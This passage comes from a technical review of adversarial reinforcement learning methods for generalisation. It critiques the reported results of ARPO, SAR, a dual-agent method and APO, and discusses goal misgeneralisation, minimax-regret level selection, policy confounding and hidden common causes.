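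ARPO's test deficit comes from a few games. Without CoinRun, its average over the remaining 12 is nearly the same as PPO's (0.213 against 0.209). In CoinRun, StarPilot and BossFight, ARPO also scored below PPO in training (4.11 against 6.87 in BossFight), so its deficit there began in learning the game. StarPilot and BossFight are both shooting games in which small projectiles matter. A generator that erased or disguised projectiles could produce this pattern, as could too strong a consistency penalty, but no published experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

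Rahman and Xue defend ARPO by arguing that all three methods did poorly in training on Ninja, Plunder, Chaser and Heist, and so could hardly do well in testing. Without those four games, ARPO leads PPO in seven games and trails in five. However, the argument doesn't fit Ninja, where ARPO and PPO both scored about 8.1 in training, nearly as much as in Jumper. It does fit Heist, where all three methods scored about 2 on the test levels, while a policy that sees nothing scores 3.5.

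The same problem affects a comparison with DrAC, which applies its penalty to randomly altered frames. Rahman and Xue ran each method twice on Maze for 14 million steps. ARPO scored 8.55 in training and DrAC 7.82, but on test levels they scored 5.24 and 5.22. A policy with masked observations scores 5 in Maze, so neither method had learned much that carried over to new mazes. Rahman and Xue stress that ARPO's test score varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.24 against 1.38, but with two runs per method, each standard deviation reflects only the difference between two scores.

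They also trained ARPO on 100, 200 and 500 levels of FruitBot. Training scores stayed similar, while test scores rose with the number of levels. They suggest that the wider variety of styles could explain the rise. PPO also usually does better on new levels when trained on more levels, so the result does not isolate the adversary's contribution.

### ARPO on distracted robots

Rahman and Xue used two tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, Walker walk and Cheetah run. One setting had moving video backgrounds and another changed the robot's colours. Both training and testing included distractions, but the test videos were new. They ran each method three times and reported the results as learning curves.

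On Walker walk, ARPO's average was higher than PPO's in both settings, in training and in testing, and both methods beat SAC, the other baseline. Scores varied widely between runs, especially in testing. Some test scores were higher than the training scores, perhaps because the test videos happened to be easier.

On Cheetah run, ARPO and PPO performed about equally, and both scored far below the original benchmark results. Rahman and Xue conclude that the base algorithm must learn the task before the adversary can help. That is plausible, but it also means the result provides little evidence about spurious features.

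They summarise the Walker results with a probability of improvement, which estimates how often a random run of one method beats a random run of the other. Their range for ARPO against PPO is 50% to 100%, which they describe as strong evidence for ARPO. But two equally good methods would give 50%, so the range is compatible with no benefit as well as a large one.

Two smaller experiments used Walker walk with video backgrounds. In the first, ARPO did better than colour jitter on the test videos, mostly early on, but slightly worse in training. In the second, Rahman and Xue added ARPO's adversary to SAC instead of PPO. This improved training, but the test advantage was slight and later disappeared. The first result is more encouraging because the gain appeared in testing rather than in training.

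### SAR on Procgen

Lee and colleagues chose eight Procgen games, four whose training and test levels look very different and four whose levels differ less in appearance. They reran all the baselines, which is better than copying scores from other papers, and ran each method three times.

| Game | PPO | UCB-DrAC | MixStyle | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 30.37 ± 11.14 | 33.17 ± 6.37 | 25.70 ± 8.13 | 35.87 ± 9.13 |
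| Climber | 6.73 ± 1.27 | 9.43 ± 1.35 | 7.37 ± 2.71 | 7.93 ± 1.10 |
| Jumper | 6.00 ± 2.65 | 5.67 ± 0.58 | 6.00 ± 2.65 | 6.33 ± 1.15 |
| Ninja | 6.00 ± 2.83 | 6.33 ± 1.53 | 8.67 ± 1.53 | 8.33 ± 1.15 |
| CoinRun | 8.67 ± 1.15 | 9.00 ± 1.00 | 9.33 ± 0.58 | 9.00 ± 1.00 |
| Maze | 4.67 ± 0.58 | 7.33 ± 1.53 | 5.33 ± 0.58 | 5.00 ± 1.00 |
| BigFish | 10.37 ± 3.27 | 9.37 ± 3.16 | 9.00 ± 2.94 | 13.20 ± 6.16 |
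| Dodgeball | 4.13 ± 1.75 | 8.13 ± 1.33 | 3.60 ± 2.31 | 3.60 ± 2.23 |

SAR has the best average rank of the eight methods tested, 2.9, followed by UCB-DrAC at 3.1, a difference of two places in total over eight games. The paper's text claims three first places for SAR, but its table shows two, in StarPilot and BigFish, and three for UCB-DrAC. The text also claims seven top-three finishes for SAR, which is correct only if tied methods share a place and the next method takes the place directly after. Under the ranking that gives the average of 2.9, SAR has five.

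Ranks also don't show the size of the differences. In Dodgeball, UCB-DrAC scored more than twice as much as SAR. Over the seven games other than Ninja, the normalised average is 0.49 for UCB-DrAC, 0.40 for SAR and 0.34 for PPO. SAR beat UCB-DrAC by 2 points in Ninja, so including that game would cut UCB-DrAC's lead over SAR from 0.09 to about 0.04 if Ninja's range is similar to Jumper's.

The evidence that SAR outperforms PPO is stronger. SAR has the higher average in seven of eight games. If the two were equally good, SAR would lead in at least seven only about 3.5% of the time. But three of its leads, in Jumper, CoinRun and Maze, are only a third of a point, or one extra success in 30 episodes.

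The way SAR's settings were chosen may also have inflated its scores. Lee and colleagues searched for the best adversary and value weights, and used different ones for different games. They do not say whether the search used training or test scores. If it used test scores, the chosen settings would have won partly by luck. The published weights allow six combinations, and SAR's average in StarPilot has a standard error of about 5.3. If six settings were equally good and each had that much noise, the best score would be about 6.7 points too high on average, more than SAR's 5.5-point lead over PPO.

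Smoothing the learning curves removes much of the StarPilot lead. Lee and colleagues smoothed the curves for their ablation, an experiment that removes parts of the method one at a time.

| StarPilot, smoothed scores | Test score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 27.09 ± 0.83 |
| MixStyle | 26.81 ± 0.89 |
| SAR without the adversarial loss | 27.44 ± 2.59 |
| SAR without the value penalty | 29.28 ± 7.79 |
| SAR | 28.92 ± 4.60 |
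| SAR with random shifts | 30.76 ± 0.90 |
| SAR with coloured cutouts | 33.72 ± 1.16 |

SAR now leads PPO by 1.8 points instead of 5.5. The adversarial loss accounts for 1.5 of those points, with a standard error of about 3, so its effect can't be distinguished from zero. Adding coloured cutouts to SAR raised the score by 4.8 points, more than three times the apparent effect of the adversary. This is the only ablation in the paper that removes the adversarial loss altogether, and it covers a single game.

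Lee and colleagues also tested whether delaying the adversary helps, switching on the adversarial loss at the start of a 50-million-step run, after 10 million steps or after 25 million. The latest start gave a higher final average than the earliest in seven of the eight games, for example 34.0 against 27.6 in StarPilot and 8.3 against 6.0 in Ninja. The exception was Climber, with 6.5 against 8.4. An adversary may interfere with a policy that has not yet learned the game. The result would also fit an adversary that mostly hurts performance whenever it is active, and a comparison run without any adversary would have helped to separate these explanations.

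Lee and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that SAR ignores style. On unseen StarPilot levels, saliency maps highlighted more of the background for PPO than for SAR. They also trained a separate network to rebuild frames from SAR's features. The rebuilt frames kept the ships and enemies but made different backgrounds look similar. This is consistent with SAR ignoring style, although they show no frames rebuilt from PPO's features for comparison.

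SAR has 1.15 million parameters during training, compared with 0.63 million for PPO. SAR took 13.4 seconds to collect 256 time steps and make one update, about twice as long as PPO (6.5 seconds) and about as long as UCB-DrAC (12.8 seconds). MixStyle took 6.7 seconds, only slightly longer than PPO.

### SAR on distracted control tasks

This experiment is a harder test of generalisation because the policies trained without distractions. Lee and colleagues trained on four control tasks for 500,000 steps, with three runs per method, and then tested with camera shifts, colour changes and 60 background videos together. The camera and colour changes had strength 0.3 in the moderate setting and 0.5 in the hard setting. SAR builds on SAC here, so comparing the two isolates the effect of SAR's additions. DrQ adds image shifts to SAC.

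| Task | Test | SAC | DrQ | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | Clean | 373 ± 89 | 930 ± 23 | 325 ± 57 |
| | Moderate | 96 ± 10 | 126 ± 33 | 139 ± 19 |
| | Hard | 85 ± 8 | 80 ± 11 | 112 ± 15 |
| Cartpole balance | Clean | 996 ± 1 | 996 ± 3 | 990 ± 5 |
| | Moderate | 262 ± 20 | 246 ± 15 | 266 ± 26 |
| | Hard | 251 ± 12 | 240 ± 26 | 261 ± 17 |
| Reacher easy | Clean | 197 ± 7 | 844 ± 63 | 177 ± 51 |
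| | Moderate | 88 ± 11 | 83 ± 10 | 98 ± 13 |
| | Hard | 72 ± 11 | 78 ± 3 | 93 ± 10 |
| Cheetah run | Clean | 316 ± 159 | 332 ± 21 | 304 ± 80 |
| | Moderate | 55 ± 10 | 47 ± 8 | 49 ± 11 |
| | Hard | 53 ± 15 | 33 ± 13 | 46 ± 13 |

SAR beat SAC under distraction in three of the four tasks and scored slightly lower in Cheetah. The clearest gain was in Walker, where SAR led by 43 points in the moderate setting, or about 3.5 standard errors. Across the four tasks, SAR averaged 138 in the moderate setting and SAC averaged 125. In the clean test, SAR averaged 449, SAC 471 and DrQ 776.

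All the methods largely failed once the distractions were on. SAR had the best average rank (1.25, against 2.1 for SAC), but only among policies that had lost most of their ability. On Walker, SAR kept 43% of its clean score and DrQ only 14%, but SAR's clean score was much lower. With distractions, SAR scored 139 and DrQ 126.

SAR's clean Walker score is 48 points below SAC's, with a standard error of about 61, so the adversary's effect on the clean score is uncertain. With the adversary delayed until step 300,000, SAR's clean Walker score rose from 325 to 420, but its moderate score fell from 139 to 113 and its hard score from 112 to 88, close to SAC's. This also hints at a trade-off between clean and distracted performance. Scores on Cartpole and Reacher moved in the same directions, while those on Cheetah moved in the opposite directions. Training longer with the adversary may help with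 distractions absent from training, whereas on Procgen a later start gave better results.

### The dual-agent method

Xie and Zhang tested their method on eight hard-mode games, with PPO and DAAC as baselines. Like IDAAC, DAAC uses separate policy and value networks, but it has no discriminator. Their table gives the average test return over all of training, not the return at the end.

| Game | PPO | DAAC | Dual-agent, agent 1 |
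|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 0.49 | 1.19 | 7.90 |
| BossFight | 6.20 | 4.66 | 7.96 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.16 | 1.85 | 2.77 |
| Chaser | 2.63 | 1.96 | 4.22 |
| Climber | 3.23 | 3.30 | 4.47 |
| CoinRun | 4.59 | 6.74 | 6.71 |
| Dodgeball | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| FruitBot | 1.04 | −0.86 | 8.03 |
| Average | 2.87 | 2.53 | 5.45 |

The second agent averaged 5.51. The two agents' near-identical results are reassuring, but the agents trained together, so they do not count as independent runs.

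BigFish and FruitBot account for about 70% of the gain in the average score. Normalising the scores changes which games contribute most to the gain, but the improvement is still clear. Over the six games other than BossFight and FruitBot, the average normalised score rises from 0.06 to 0.20, and CoinRun accounts for about half of that increase. DAAC matched the dual-agent score in CoinRun without an adversary.

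A test score averaged over training depends on both how fast a method learns and how good its final policy is. Suppose two methods train for 50 million steps, and both go from a test score of 0 to 10. One rises steadily over the first 10 million steps and then stays level, while the other rises steadily over all 50 million. Their averages are 9 and 5, although their final policies are equally good.

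This matters most in BigFish and FruitBot, where PPO's averages of 0.49 and 1.04 suggest it had barely learned to play. Xie and Zhang report that their method also improved training performance. A policy that has learned the game will beat one that has not on both training and unseen levels, so the gains in these two games are weak evidence that the method reduced reliance on scenery. PPO might also have caught up if trained for the full 200 million steps.

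The experiments do not isolate the adversary's effect. One useful control would keep the two encoders and the consistency penalty, which makes each agent steady under an exchange, but remove the term that rewards disrupting the other agent. Another would give PPO the same total computation as the pair. Without these controls, the improvement could come from the competition, the consistency penalty alone, or training a second network. The improvement is still the largest Procgen gain that any of these max-min studies reports over its own PPO baseline.

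### APO on simulated robots

Rahman and Xue tested APO on six tasks with large state vectors, using a four-legged robot and a simulated dog, and on six tasks with added noisy inputs. They ran each method ten times. The scores are training returns, so they don't measure how well a policy performs on a new task.

APO beat PPO in all 12 tasks, often by several standard deviations. On Walker walk with noisy inputs, APO scored 585 ± 69 and PPO scored 154 ± 28, a difference large enough to establish with ten runs.

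The paper summarises the results by dividing each score by PPO's. The last row here recalculates the noisy-input average without the two Hopper tasks.

| Average score relative to PPO | PPO | DrAC | RAD | APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large state vectors, 6 tasks | 1 | 1.68 | 1.64 | 1.81 |
| Noisy inputs, 6 tasks | 1 | 3.22 | 6.28 | 7.95 |
| Noisy inputs without Hopper | 1 | 1.86 | 2.39 | 2.62 |

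The figure of 7.95 depends mostly on Hopper. PPO scored 1.4 on that task, with a standard deviation of 3.7, so APO's score of 30.4 counts as a 22-fold improvement over a baseline that is hard to distinguish from zero. Without Hopper, APO's gain is still large, at 2.6 times PPO's score.

RAD is a better baseline than PPO for judging the adversary, because APO also rescales its observations at random by default, and RAD does the same without an adversary. APO scored higher than RAD in 10 of the 12 tasks, which would happen about 2% of the time if the two were equally good. Most of the differences are small relative to the spread between runs. The main exception is Quadruped run, where APO scored 269 and RAD scored 158. The adversary probably helps learning a little, but most of the gain over PPO seems to come from random rescaling.

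### Thinker and policy-aware augmentation

Thinker redraws frames with a fixed generator, so its results show what style transfer can do without a game between two networks. Rahman and Xue tested it on Maze, CaveFlyer, Dodgeball and Jumper, which they chose for their large generalisation gaps. They report box plots of five runs instead of averages.

Thinker's median and quartile scores on the test levels were higher than those of PPO and of RAD with coloured cutouts in all four games. In training, it beat PPO in Jumper and did about as well as PPO in the other three. One would expect a method that removes spurious features to improve test scores while leaving training scores similar, a pattern mostly missing from ARPO's results on Procgen. But the four games were chosen for their large gaps, which favours Thinker, and five runs give only rough quartiles.

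RAD with random crops, one of the baselines in that study, earned no meaningful reward in any of the four games, and a run took about 30 hours, compared with 14 for Thinker. The poor reward is surprising because Raileanu and colleagues had found crops to be the best augmentation for DrAC in about half of Procgen's games. The failure may come from how RAD uses crops or from this implementation, so it is not good evidence that style transfer beats cropping in general.

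Zhang and Guo tested policy-aware augmentation on StarPilot, Dodgeball, Climber and FruitBot. They report that it greatly outperformed PPO, and that the version with mixup also beat mixreg, an earlier method that blends pairs of frames.

Their design makes these claims hard to interpret as zero-shot generalisation. They describe a pool of 500 levels for testing and train on 125, 250 or all 500 of them. With 500 training levels, the test would contain no unseen levels, and with 125, a quarter of the test levels would be familiar. In the 125-level case, a policy that scored 10 on familiar levels and 6 on new ones would average 7 on the test.

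The amount of experience also grows with the number of levels. Each of the 3,054 training rounds collects 256 steps per training level, or about 98 million steps in total with 125 levels and 391 million with 500. Methods can still be compared fairly at the same number of levels, but differences between settings may reflect the amount of experience as well as the variety of levels.

### Comparing results across studies

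Scores from different studies can't be ranked together because their PPO baselines differ. On BigFish's easy test levels, PPO scored 2.24 in the ARPO study and 10.37 in the SAR study, which trained five times as long. It scored 4.3 in both Laskin and colleagues' experiments and Bertoin and Rachelson's. ARPO's score of 2.92 beats PPO in its own study but is lower than the PPO scores in the other three.

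These studies include few direct comparisons between adversarial methods. Xie and Zhang discuss ARPO but do not run it. Lee and colleagues ran DARL, the method with a background discriminator, and its average rank was 4.5, compared with 2.9 for SAR. DARL scored best in Jumper and tied for best in CoinRun, but in StarPilot it scored 21.97, well below PPO's 30.37.

A more informative experiment would run ARPO, SAR and the dual-agent method on all 16 games with the same network, budget and tuning effort, and ten or more runs each. It would also test a version of each method that keeps the consistency penalty but replaces the adversary's alterations with random ones of the same kind. The difference in results between each method and its random version would measure what the max-min game contributes.

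## Correlations that a change of appearance cannot break

The adversaries described so far alter the policy's observations or internal features, but not the level itself. Changing a frame's appearance does not break correlations between two elements of the game, or correlations that come from the route the agent takes. Breaking these correlations requires changing the level, the starting position or the reward.

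### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun's coin is always at the far right of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin and no other reward, and then tested them on levels with the coin placed at random. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than its training reward.

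The share of levels in which the agent gets the coin can hide this failure, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have gained the extra 3.63 percentage points just by avoiding monsters and lava. To account for accidental hits, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than that, so they did not ignore it completely.

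Langosco and colleagues ran two further tests to find out what the network had learned instead. The value function's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and adding or removing the coin made no clear difference in 950 images. They then made the end wall permeable. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases. The policy had learned to move right, while the value function had learned to favour being next to the wall.

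Repainting the training levels cannot correct this. Whatever the colours, a policy that runs right and a policy that heads for the coin take the same actions and earn the same reward, and both can have a consistency penalty of zero on repainted frames. Letting the adversary erase the coin makes things worse, because the coin-seeking policy then changes its action and is penalised, while the right-running policy is not. This is another case in which the limit on the adversary determines what the policy learns to ignore. Moving the coin within the image also fails, because the correct action changes with the coin's position and the penalty discourages any change of action.

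In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Random recolouring during training would make colour unreliable and push the policy towards the line's shape. That would be an improvement only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the training reward is the same for both goals.

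The simplest remedy is to move the coin in some training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in 2% of them, agents pursued the coin much more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin's position varied only within the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent could cope with coins anywhere.

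A maze version of the experiment needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The amount of variation that works in one game is therefore a poor predictor of the amount another game needs.

*CoinRun* describes a different remedy, an algorithm called ACE, which continues learning on the test levels without reward information. In one example, the ACE agent goes back for the coin, while the standard agent stays stuck. ACE needs access to the changed levels before the final test, so it is not a zero-shot method.

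### Choosing levels by regret

A designer who knows that the coin's position is the problem can vary it. An adversary that chooses levels could vary it without being told, if it could identify the levels where the policy fails. It can do this using the policy's regret, which is the best return any policy could get in a level minus the return this policy gets.

Suppose CoinRun has three kinds of level, and the coin gives a reward of 1. An agent that runs right hits a coin placed in the middle of the level half the time.

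| Coin's position | Share of training | Best return | Return from running right | Return from seeking the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 98% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In the middle | 1% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Behind a solid wall | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Running right has an average return of 0.985 over the training levels, and seeking the coin has an average of 0.990. Ordinary training may not be precise enough to detect a difference of 0.005. An adversary that minimizes return does not help, because it chooses the level with the walled-off coin, where every policy gets zero. An adversary that maximizes regret chooses the level with the coin in the middle, where running right has a regret of 0.5. Seeking the coin has zero regret in all three kinds of level, so minimax regret, which selects the policy whose highest regret is smallest, favors it over running right.

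This kind of adversary also avoids a weakness of the consistency penalty. In the two-weight example, an adversary that flipped the exit in the image favoured the policy that followed the background. If the adversary instead builds a level with the exit on the other side, the reward moves with the exit, and any reliance on the background lowers the policy's reward when the two disagree. Following the exit therefore remains the safest policy whether the adversary flips the exit, the background or both. The designer does not have to specify which features matter, as the designer of an image adversary must when setting limits on what it can change.

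In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove two results about this choice of objective. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the wrong goal falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the right goal. In the example, levels with the coin in the middle are distinguishing for any $C$ below 0.5. A fraction $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger fraction $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing. In the remaining levels, a policy that is perfect for the wrong goal also earns the best return for the right goal.

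The first theorem assumes that ordinary training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one policy that meets this standard pursues the wrong goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return there. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.4$, training could produce a policy that falls more than 0.4 short in deployment.

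The second theorem applies to training that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible maximum regret. The resulting policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen, so with the same $\varepsilon$ it loses at most 0.02. This holds because a policy that can see everything about a level could in principle play each one perfectly. The smallest possible maximum regret is therefore zero, and the trained policy's maximum regret is at most $\varepsilon$. The deployment levels are one of the mixes the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret on them cannot exceed that maximum.

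The two theorems differ less than they seem to. The first shows that a bad policy is possible, but not how likely training is to find one. The second uses the same $\varepsilon$ for a much harder task, because a policy can do well on average while failing badly in rare levels. The difficulty then lies in finding the worst levels and learning to play them.

The guarantee also weakens when the policy cannot see the whole level. If two levels look identical but need different actions, no policy is best in both, so some regret is unavoidable. Training may then concentrate on levels with a lot of unavoidable regret and stop improving the policy on levels where it could still do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to the bound to account for this.

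### Regret methods in mazes

The experiments test the idea in three maze games on a 13 by 13 grid. In the first, a mouse seeks cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese usually sits on a dish. The observation encodes the dish six times, which strengthens its signal much as scaling up the background did in the two-weight example. In the third, the mouse collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense, but the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

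All methods used PPO. The baseline drew its training levels at random from a fixed distribution. One regret method, robust prioritised level replay, keeps a store of levels, estimates the policy's regret in each, and trains on those with the highest estimates. It can only reuse levels it has already drawn. A second method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits made changes such as moving walls or the mouse's starting point, but did not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

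The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

- With the cheese in the corner, the baseline pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. All the regret methods worked at 1%, and some at lower shares.
- With the dish, the baseline already worked at 1%.
- With keys and chests, the baseline again needed about 10%. ACCEL did worse than the baseline when it had to estimate regret from experience.

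The last failure comes from estimating regret. Calculating the true regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown, so the practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. Suppose an agent keeps collecting keys and has never opened more than one of three chests. Its best and current returns are both 1, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. The adversary then discards a level that the agent needs. Levels with few chests are prone to this, because an agent is unlikely to open them all by chance.

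To see how much the estimate mattered, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculated the best return with a graph algorithm that solves each maze. Using these values, agents trained with ACCEL pursued the right goal in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. This is strong evidence for the objective, but few real tasks have such an algorithm.

No replay method can find a level where the intended goal and the wrong one require different behaviour if the training distribution contains none. ACCEL could still prevent misgeneralisation in that case if its edits could create such levels. The designer therefore does not have to know which wrong goal the policy might adopt, but such levels must be within the adversary's reach. The reward must also be correct in those levels, and it may not be if the designer has only considered levels with the coin at the end.

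### Policy confounding in a corridor

Policy confounding comes from the agent's own routine. *Breaking Habits* illustrates it with Key2Door, a corridor with positions numbered 0 to 6, a key at the beginning and a door at the end. The agent observes its position and whether it has the key, and it can move left or right. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key, no reward for reaching it without the key, and a penalty of 0.01 for each step.

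In training, the agent always starts at position 2. Under a good policy, it fetches the key and then moves right until it reaches the door, so it visits positions 3 to 6 only when it has the key. At those positions, the policy can choose the correct action from position alone and ignore whether the agent has the key. If a test starts the agent at position 6 without the key, a policy that ignores the key moves it right, and it fails to open the door.

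Both inputs are genuine parts of the state, so there is no irrelevant visual detail to change. A consistency penalty with an adversary that flips the key input would strengthen the habit of ignoring the key, because a policy that ignores it has a divergence of zero. An adversary that chose starting positions by regret would be more useful. From position 6 without the key, going right is worth 0, while going left is worth 0.759 even under a policy that takes the best action only 90% of the time, so the regret of going right is at least 0.759.

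The remedy in *Breaking Habits* requires no adversary. Policy-gradient algorithms can weight each update by the Q-value, which is the estimated return after an action, or by the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the value function's estimate. Suppose the value function takes only the agent's position as input. Its estimate for position 6 then averages the returns from visits with and without the key, weighted by how often each occurs. The table shows the weight given to moving right from position 6.

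| Probability of taking the best action | Visits to position 6 with the key | Q-value with key | Advantage with key | Q-value without key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

With Q-values, every success with the key strongly reinforces moving right, and a failure without the key has no effect because its weight is zero. With advantages, a routine success barely changes the policy, while a rare failure strongly discourages the action.

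The paper expresses this as an identity,

$$A = (1 - P)\,(Q - \tilde{Q})$$

where $P$ is the probability of this state and action among all those that look the same to the value function, $Q$ is the return that follows, and $\tilde{Q}$ is the average return of the alternatives. In the first row, $P$ for moving right with the key is 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416 and $\tilde{Q}$ is about 0.477, so the advantage is 0.584 × 0.523, or about 0.305. The more common a state and action become, the smaller the factor $1 - P$.

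The identity is exact, but it does not by itself show that advantages lead to a better policy. *Breaking Habits* acknowledges that subtracting the value estimate leaves the average gradient unchanged. The benefit comes from training on limited batches, which may contain no visits to position 6 without the key. In such batches, advantages keep routine successes from dominating the policy's updates. They cannot supply the missing visits, and such visits become very rare as the policy improves.

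In the experiments, agents trained with advantages did well in Key2Door and two similar gridworlds, even when forced off their usual route. Agents trained with Q-values did well in training but poorly off the route. The result held for both PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, with ten runs each. The divergence between the policy's action probabilities with and without the key also supports the explanation, since it showed that agents trained with advantages kept using the key input, while those trained with Q-values could come to ignore it.

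PPO uses advantages by default, but Suau and colleagues had found that it performed poorly in such tests. *Breaking Habits* attributes this to advantage normalisation. Most implementations of PPO subtract the mean from the advantages in each batch and divide by their standard deviation. Suppose 90% of a batch has an advantage of 0.006 and the rest has −0.044. The mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so 0.006 becomes 0.33, and routine successes regain much of their influence. In Key2Door, agents trained with normalisation failed the test away from the usual route, which fits this explanation.

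Larger batches also helped agents trained with Q-values in two of the three gridworlds, but had little effect in the third. All three were built to expose policy confounding, and the paper draws no conclusion about larger tasks. Turning off normalisation is easy to try in an image-based game, but there is no evidence here that it would stop a policy from relying on the Sonic timer.

### Hidden common causes

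da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe doctors who choose aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient's condition is severe. Severity is then a hidden common cause of the treatment and of worse outcomes, so the records can make a useful treatment look harmful. Made-up numbers show the size the error can reach.

| | Severe cases (half of patients) | Mild cases (half of patients) |
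|---|---|---|
| Share given aggressive treatment | 90% | 10% |
| Recovery with aggressive treatment | 40% | 90% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 80% |

Aggressive treatment raises the recovery rate in both severe and milder cases. But 90% of the patients who received it were severe cases, so only 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 90% = 45% of them recovered, compared with 74% of those who did not receive it. If doctors gave the treatment to everyone, 65% would recover, compared with 50% if they gave it to no one.

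The difference lies in how the average weights the hidden cause $u$:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a, u]\,P(u \mid s, a), \qquad \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \mathrm{do}(a)] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a, u]\,P(u \mid s)$$

The first expression describes what happened when someone chose action $a$. The second uses the "do" notation from causal inference and describes what would happen if one imposed $a$ regardless of the hidden cause.

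This error mainly affects learning from records of other people's decisions. An agent that chooses actions only from its own observations cannot respond to a cause it does not observe, so the two weightings are equal and the two averages agree. A hidden cause harms such an agent by correlating parts of the state. For example, a game's designer might give each level a hidden theme, so that levels with one theme have the exit on the right and a blue background, while levels with another have the exit on the left and a brown background.

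*Seeing Is Not Believing* (Ding et al., 2023) addresses correlations of this kind with a robust decision process, which trains the policy for the worst case over the causal structure that generates the states. The policy therefore has to handle states in which the hidden theme no longer links the exit to the background. A method that only lets each number in the state shift slightly would leave the two correlated.

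The two-weight policies show why this helps. Let $q$ be the probability that the exit and background agree, which is 1 in training.

| Policy | Right action when $q = 1$ | When $q = 0.5$ | When $q = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), exit only | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1), both | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2), background only | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Any $q$ below 1 favours the policy that follows the exit, so the adversary only has to weaken the correlation, not reverse it.

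Producing the new states is difficult. If a brown background never appears with an exit on the right, the training data contain no record of what happens in that case. The method needs a simulator that can create the combination, or a causal model that predicts its next state and reward. A model learned from the same data could rely on the background instead of the exit, because both predict the reward equally well. The method must also represent the exit and the background as separate variables to break the link between them, which is easy with a short state vector but hard with raw pixels.

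da Costa Cunha and colleagues' own experiments show how much prior knowledge can contribute. Their algorithm CausalPPO removed 99.8% to 100% of the performance gap caused by a spurious feature in a pole-balancing task. But it ignores spurious features by construction, so the result mainly confirms that a policy without access to a feature cannot depend on it. Another of their algorithms, CAE-PPO, has a harder job, because it infers the hidden cause from the agent's trajectories. They report that it closed 101% of the gap between a standard agent and an oracle. They built the test environments specifically for causal problems, so neither figure says much about performance in an ordinary game.

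### Forces and rearranged objects

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto and colleagues also train a policy against an adversary, but their adversary applies forces to the agent. The policy and the adversary learn together in a zero-sum game. A push changes the robot's position and speed, so the reward reflects whether the policy recovers well. The method therefore doesn't need the consistency penalty's assumption that the right action stays the same.

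Applying forces to the agent addresses a different problem from Ding and colleagues' method. A policy that can withstand a shove may still follow the background, because pushing the robot does not break the correlation between the background and the exit. Similarly, pushing a CoinRun agent would not move the coin. Pushes might help with policy confounding if they could carry the agent off its usual route. In Key2Door, an adversary would have to move the agent to position 3 or beyond before it picked up the key.

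Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, instead let an adversary rearrange objects before an episode starts. They used Overcooked, a game in which two characters make and serve onion soup, with one policy controlling both. The adversary can make up to three changes, each of which puts an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot. Every resulting arrangement could occur in normal play. The problem is

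$$\max_\pi \min_{\hat{s}_0} \rho(\pi, \hat{s}_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(s_0, \hat{s}_0) \le 3$$

where $s_0$ is the normal starting state, $\hat{s}_0$ is the altered one, $\rho$ is the policy's expected return, and $D$ counts the changes.

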